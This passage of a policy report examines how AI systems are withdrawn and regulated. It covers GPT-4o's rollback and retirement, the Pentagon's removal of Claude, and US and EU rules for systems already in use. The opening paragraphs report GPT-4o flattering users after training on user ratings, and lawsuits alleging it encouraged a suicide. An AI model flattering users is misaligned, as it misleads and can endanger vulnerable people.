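The update had also made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI thinks may have weakened the model's protection against flattery. People who enjoy being flattered will rate a flattering model highly, so the user trial had the same weakness as the training data, and the testers' vague unease was better evidence than the trial's numbers.

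Withdrawing GPT-4o entirely was much harder. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI reported that the new model flattered users in under 6% of replies on a test designed to provoke flattery, down from 14.5%. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

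OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August partly for safety and partly to spare users from choosing among a long list of models. Reversing the removal kept the model more prone to flattery in use for another six months, mostly among the people who liked it best. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him, and other families later brought similar cases. OpenAI denies responsibility.

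In the British police case, the forces complained about the higher match threshold, but a false match would have hurt other people. With GPT-4o, the people who protested the withdrawal and the people the model could harm probably overlapped. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a delusion may be among the last to want it switched off. Protests are therefore good evidence that a withdrawal will hurt people, but not that the model is safe for them.

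On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the share applies to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous fall. The figure also understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if everyone could, because free users had lost access to it in August 2025.

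Those restrictions probably made the final withdrawal easier. OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to subscribers and made another model the default, so fewer people formed a habit of using it, and those who didn't care much about it had six months to stop using it. Users still campaigned to keep it, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The drawback of the gradual approach was that the people most attached to GPT-4o, who may also have been the most at risk from it, kept using it the longest.

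### Comparing the withdrawals

The table treats the three GPT-4o decisions separately, because they differed so much in notice and outcome.

| Withdrawal | Time in use | Notice | Substitute | Time to complete | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About 15 months | 180 days | No other model publicly known on classified networks at first | About 7 months | Critical work with no alternative |
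| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older Claude models and rivals | Same day, reversed after 19 days | None |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older or rival models, with weaker cybersecurity skills | Same day, partly reversed after 14 days | None at first, then approved US organizations |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | None | The previous version | About a day | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | GPT-5 | Days, then reversed for subscribers | None at first |
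| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Newer OpenAI models | Same day | Developers using OpenAI's programming interface |

Time in use did not determine how long a withdrawal took. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in a day after 21 months of use, while the Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude after 15. Part of the reason is that the table measures different things. OpenAI's one day covers only switching off its own product, and its customers adjusted afterward. The Pentagon was the customer, so its seven months include the work of adjusting. A supplier's shutdown date is therefore weak evidence of when its customers will have recovered.

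Claude was also harder to replace because the Pentagon had to approve other models before it could switch to them. If it had approved a second model in 2025, much of the approval work would have been finished when the dispute began. How long a model has been in use matters more for the rest of the work of switching, such as rebuilding workflows and learning where the new model goes wrong.

Longer notice makes a withdrawal easier for users but keeps the component in use for longer. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk and then used it in a war for months. That was dangerous if the risk was as serious as officials said. If it wasn't, the long notice did little harm, but the case for the ban was weak. Deciding how much notice to give would be harder with a component known to make dangerous errors, because it would make more of them each month it stayed in use.

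A deadline also works better when people believe it, since those who expect a reversal have little reason to prepare. Some federal staff delayed replacing Claude because they expected a settlement. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have encouraged users to campaign again in February. An organization that might back down should decide whether it will before it announces a date.

In each of these cases, users could move to another AI model, even if it took the Pentagon months to approve one. None of the withdrawals showed what happens when users return entirely to manual work. The few signs, such as Pentagon staff going back to Excel, suggest that this would be far harder than changing models.

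## What happened when safety rules reached systems already in use

In the withdrawals described so far, a government or a supplier removed one named model. A general safety rule applies to many systems, and the organizations using AI often decide for themselves which of their systems it covers. The United States gave its federal agencies until April 3, 2026, to add safeguards to their riskiest AI or stop using it. The European Union exempted most existing systems until someone changes them.

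### The American rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set the rule in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets federal benefits. An official who thinks one of these isn't high-impact has to document that for the agency's chief AI officer.

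For each high-impact use, an agency had to:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use
- assess its likely effects, including the effects of not using AI, and have an uninvolved colleague review the assessment
- monitor it for poor performance, security problems and harm to people's rights
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
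- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had 365 days to document these safeguards, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that still fell short. Small, short pilots were exempt. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but had to recertify each waiver every year. An agency that claimed such an impediment came close to admitting in writing that it depended on the AI component, as did any Pentagon unit that asked to keep Claude.

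Agencies had about two years to prepare for the rule. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* had set similar minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, with its own deadline for shutting down tools that fell short.

### What agencies reported after the deadline

The government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former service members, had the most to report. The department filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four uses back to development or retired them, so the rule no longer applied to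 them.

Those fields are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Seven of the nine in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) are multiple choice. An agency states whether it has tested a tool, but not what error rate it found. No field covers what would happen if the agency switched the tool off. A completed form suggests that someone considered the safeguards, but an assessor would still need the test results.

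Some agencies had not fully complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it had not finished the monitoring plan or the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still had one deployed high-impact use that did not meet every requirement. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

Other agencies decided that systems they had labeled high-impact were not, which exempted those systems from the safeguards. The EPA did this with an AI records-management system, and the Energy Department did it with two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

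The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It was also still using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints. FedScoop reported, based on the department's January inventory, that agents had used the app since May 2025.

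Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department had already classed that tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver.

### What later inventories showed

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70% more than in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12% were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% that had the equivalent labels in 2024. The number of high-impact uses still rose from roughly 340 to 430, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that agencies relabeled risky tools to escape the rule. NASA alone added about 400 uses, mostly in research, and counts only one of its uses as high-impact.

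Agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. This is better evidence of relabeling, though some of those decisions were probably right, and the inventory can't show how many.

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. The department listed more than 50 high-impact uses and filled in most of the safeguard fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several odd changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool that checks travelers' identities, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabeled a license plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. The pilot exemption applies only to programs of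 limited scale and duration, and ICE did not explain in the inventory whether it had cut back the tool's use.

The department also tightened the rules for one airport screening tool by raising it to high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 (about seven years) to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the tool hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. If so, ICE may have lost little by dropping it. The department did not explain what officers now use instead, and the inventory doesn't include that information.

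The same inventory shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on these records alone. In January, the department listed an ICE translation tool as not yet deployed. The July version gives a start date of June 2025, so ICE had already been using the tool for about seven months by January. Invoices and login records would have shown that the tool was in use.

At Health and Human Services, only two of nearly 450 AI uses were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department had given four uses the equivalent labels in 2024, but none appears as high-impact on its 2025 list. One of the four helped staff with reports about the safety of children released from government care. Hundreds of these reports arrived each day, and the team reviewing them was understaffed.

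In 2024, the department wrote that this AI would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting details and checking that forms are complete. If the department removed the recommendations, it had good grounds for changing the label. If it changed only the description, it removed the safeguards from a tool that still influences which children get help first. Either way, the backlog gives managers a reason to keep the tool.

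### The "principal basis" loophole

Many of the agencies that ruled out a high-impact label argued that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, endorsed this reasoning for hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's view that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result.

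The exemption is reasonable if officials really do review the AI's output independently, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, and independent review takes time. An agency that turns to AI because it is short of staff is the least able to provide that review. The USDA official Will quoted was describing this kind of shortage.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the 2024 rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. That test would be harder to evade but would also cover many harmless search tools.

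An agency could measure the AI's influence by having one group of officials decide, for example, 100 applications with its recommendations and another group decide the same 100 without them. If two groups working without AI normally disagree on 10 applications but these groups disagree on 25, the recommendations are changing decisions. Without such a comparison, an agency has little basis for claiming that its officials decide independently.

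### Telling dependence from slow paperwork

An organization can respond to a safety rule by complying, stopping use of the component, reclassifying it, or seeking a waiver or delay. Each response can have an innocent explanation.

| Response | What would suggest dependence | What else could explain it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The forms are complete, but nobody can describe a fallback | The safeguards already existed | Dated test results with error rates |
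| Stop | Work piles up, or staff keep using the tool unofficially | Few people needed the tool | Backlogs and login records afterward |
| Reclassify | The tool and its influence stay the same | The old label was wrong, or the tool now does less | A written reason and a comparison of decisions with and without the tool |
| Waive or delay | The request names work that would stop | Reviewers are slow, or a technical standard is missing | A dated work plan and a drill without the tool |

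By this measure, the Energy Department's relabeling of Copilot looks like an honest correction, because a general office assistant rarely decides anything about a person's rights. The border agency's downgrade could also be a correction, but the agency deleted the information that would have helped show this.

A missing safeguard doesn't prove that an agency depends on an AI tool either. Experts convened by GAO, Congress's auditor, said that agencies lacked technology for using AI with appropriate privacy protections. An agency could therefore fail a privacy requirement even if it could easily do without the tool.

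The rarity of waivers is also poor evidence that agencies don't depend on their AI, because an agency can reclassify a tool instead. Reclassification removes all the safeguards at once, needs no yearly recertification, and may attract less attention. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of every such determination, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance set a publication date only for waivers. Its predecessor, *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), had required information about determinations, extensions and waivers.

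Waivers may become more common. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in effect since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's requirements for publication and yearly recertification should still apply when the department waives OMB's safeguards. Those requirements don't cover waivers of the department's additional rules, such as its ban on improper mass surveillance.

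### How the EU treats existing systems

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive tasks such as hiring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use when the requirements start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The Act's bans, however, apply to existing systems too.

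*Recital 177*, part of the explanatory introduction to the European Union's AI Act, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Existing systems never had one under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare with, and providers will have to use their judgment. Replacing the underlying model seems more likely to count than correcting a spelling mistake, but many updates fall in between.

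The exemption also covers copies. In July 2026, the European Union clarified that if a provider lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units afterward with no extra obligations. A company that sells a hiring tool to a single customer on December 1, 2027, could sell the same version to thousands more in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them.

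In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed delaying the start dates. Parliament and the member states signed the final version on July 8, 2026, less than four weeks before most high-risk requirements were due to apply.

| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
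| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the unexpected burden of compliance to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. These delays were mostly on the regulators' side and are not evidence that companies couldn't do without their AI.

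Besides giving companies time to comply, the delay extended an exemption for systems already in use. The original Article 111, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, exempted high-risk systems in use before August 2, 2026. The cutoff now follows the new start dates, so companies have 16 more months to launch hiring tools that will be exempt. Some could stay in use for many years.

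### The case for and against exempting old systems

The main arguments for the exemption in Recital 177 are legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity for people who use these systems. A company that followed the law when it built a product may no longer have the records or staff to document the design properly. If it had to withdraw the product on a fixed date, its customers would all need their fallbacks at once. Industry welcomed the delay for similar reasons, according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*.

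The American experience gives this argument some support. OMB's rule covered existing systems, and five large departments published no evidence of compliance by the deadline. A strict rule may protect people less than intended if agencies keep using the tools anyway.

The main objection is that the exemption rewards early deployment. Suppose complying would cost a company €400,000, and finishing its tests would delay the launch until just after the cut-off. If it launches early, the extra errors do €500,000 of harm, of which the company bears €100,000. The company gains €300,000 by launching early, but society as a whole, including the company, loses €100,000. Another objection is that a mistaken rejection harms a job applicant just as much when the tool is old.

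An exemption that ends when the design changes can also discourage repairs. In *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off and control changes carefully afterward. The advice is sensible, but a provider that follows it might postpone a large safety improvement because the improvement would make the system subject to the full requirements. Many organizations were slow to replace the first Epic sepsis model even without such an incentive. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating that a change made only to correct a known fault doesn't end the exemption.

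Systems built on rented language models may lose their exemption sooner, because suppliers often retire models. That depends on whether regulators treat a replacement model as a significant change.

A fixed grace period avoids most of these problems. When the EU required AI-generated content to be marked, it gave providers with systems already on the market four extra months. After that, they had to comply whether or not they had changed their systems. Four months would be too short for a medical device, but a longer grace period could work.

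### Drafting rules that are harder to avoid

A deadline works best soon after organizations adopt a component, while they can still withdraw it easily. Organizations can avoid a deadline by relabeling the component or by waiting for lawmakers to postpone the date. Some companies will have learned from the EU delay that waiting works. A regulator could set earlier dates for requirements that need no technical standard, such as listing every system and measuring its error rate. The regulator would then have that information even if the final date moved.

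A sunset clause ends permission to use a component on a set date unless someone renews it. This helps because doing nothing leads to a shutdown. OMB's rule was written to work this way, but each agency had to enforce it against itself. Renewals can also become routine, so the clause should require fresh test results and approval from someone who doesn't run the system. A useful tool could also stop because an official forgot a form. In its July inventory, Homeland Security retired a Coast Guard tool that detected people in distress in the water, and it did not give FedScoop a reason. An accidental lapse in permission for a tool like that could lead to deaths, so the rule should require a warning and a working fallback before the shutdown.

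Publishing waivers lets outsiders see where an agency thinks it can't comply. It may also lead agencies to reclassify systems instead, if that attracts less attention. A rule should therefore require at least as much explanation for lowering a system's classification as for a waiver, and keep the earlier entry visible. Under OMB's memo, the chief AI officer promotes AI adoption, oversees high-impact determinations and grants the waivers. Requiring a second signature from an official with no adoption target would make it harder to approve a waiver for convenience.

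The pilot exemption should set numerical limits on scale and duration. "Limited scale and duration" could mean 50 cases over a month or a whole region over a year. Numerical limits would have made it clear whether ICE's license plate reader qualified.

Requiring a discontinuation plan addresses dependence most directly, but such a plan is easy to fake. M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that performs badly, but the nine public fields don't cover it. The Transportation Department's AI policy (DOT, 2026) commits the department to retiring AI that is no longer suitable for its purpose. Such a commitment is hard to enforce without a named person, a trigger and a tested replacement. Regulators could ask for the date of the last shutdown drill, the number of cases staff completed and the expected time to restore normal service. Drills take staff away from other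 work, so it makes sense to require them only for high-impact uses.
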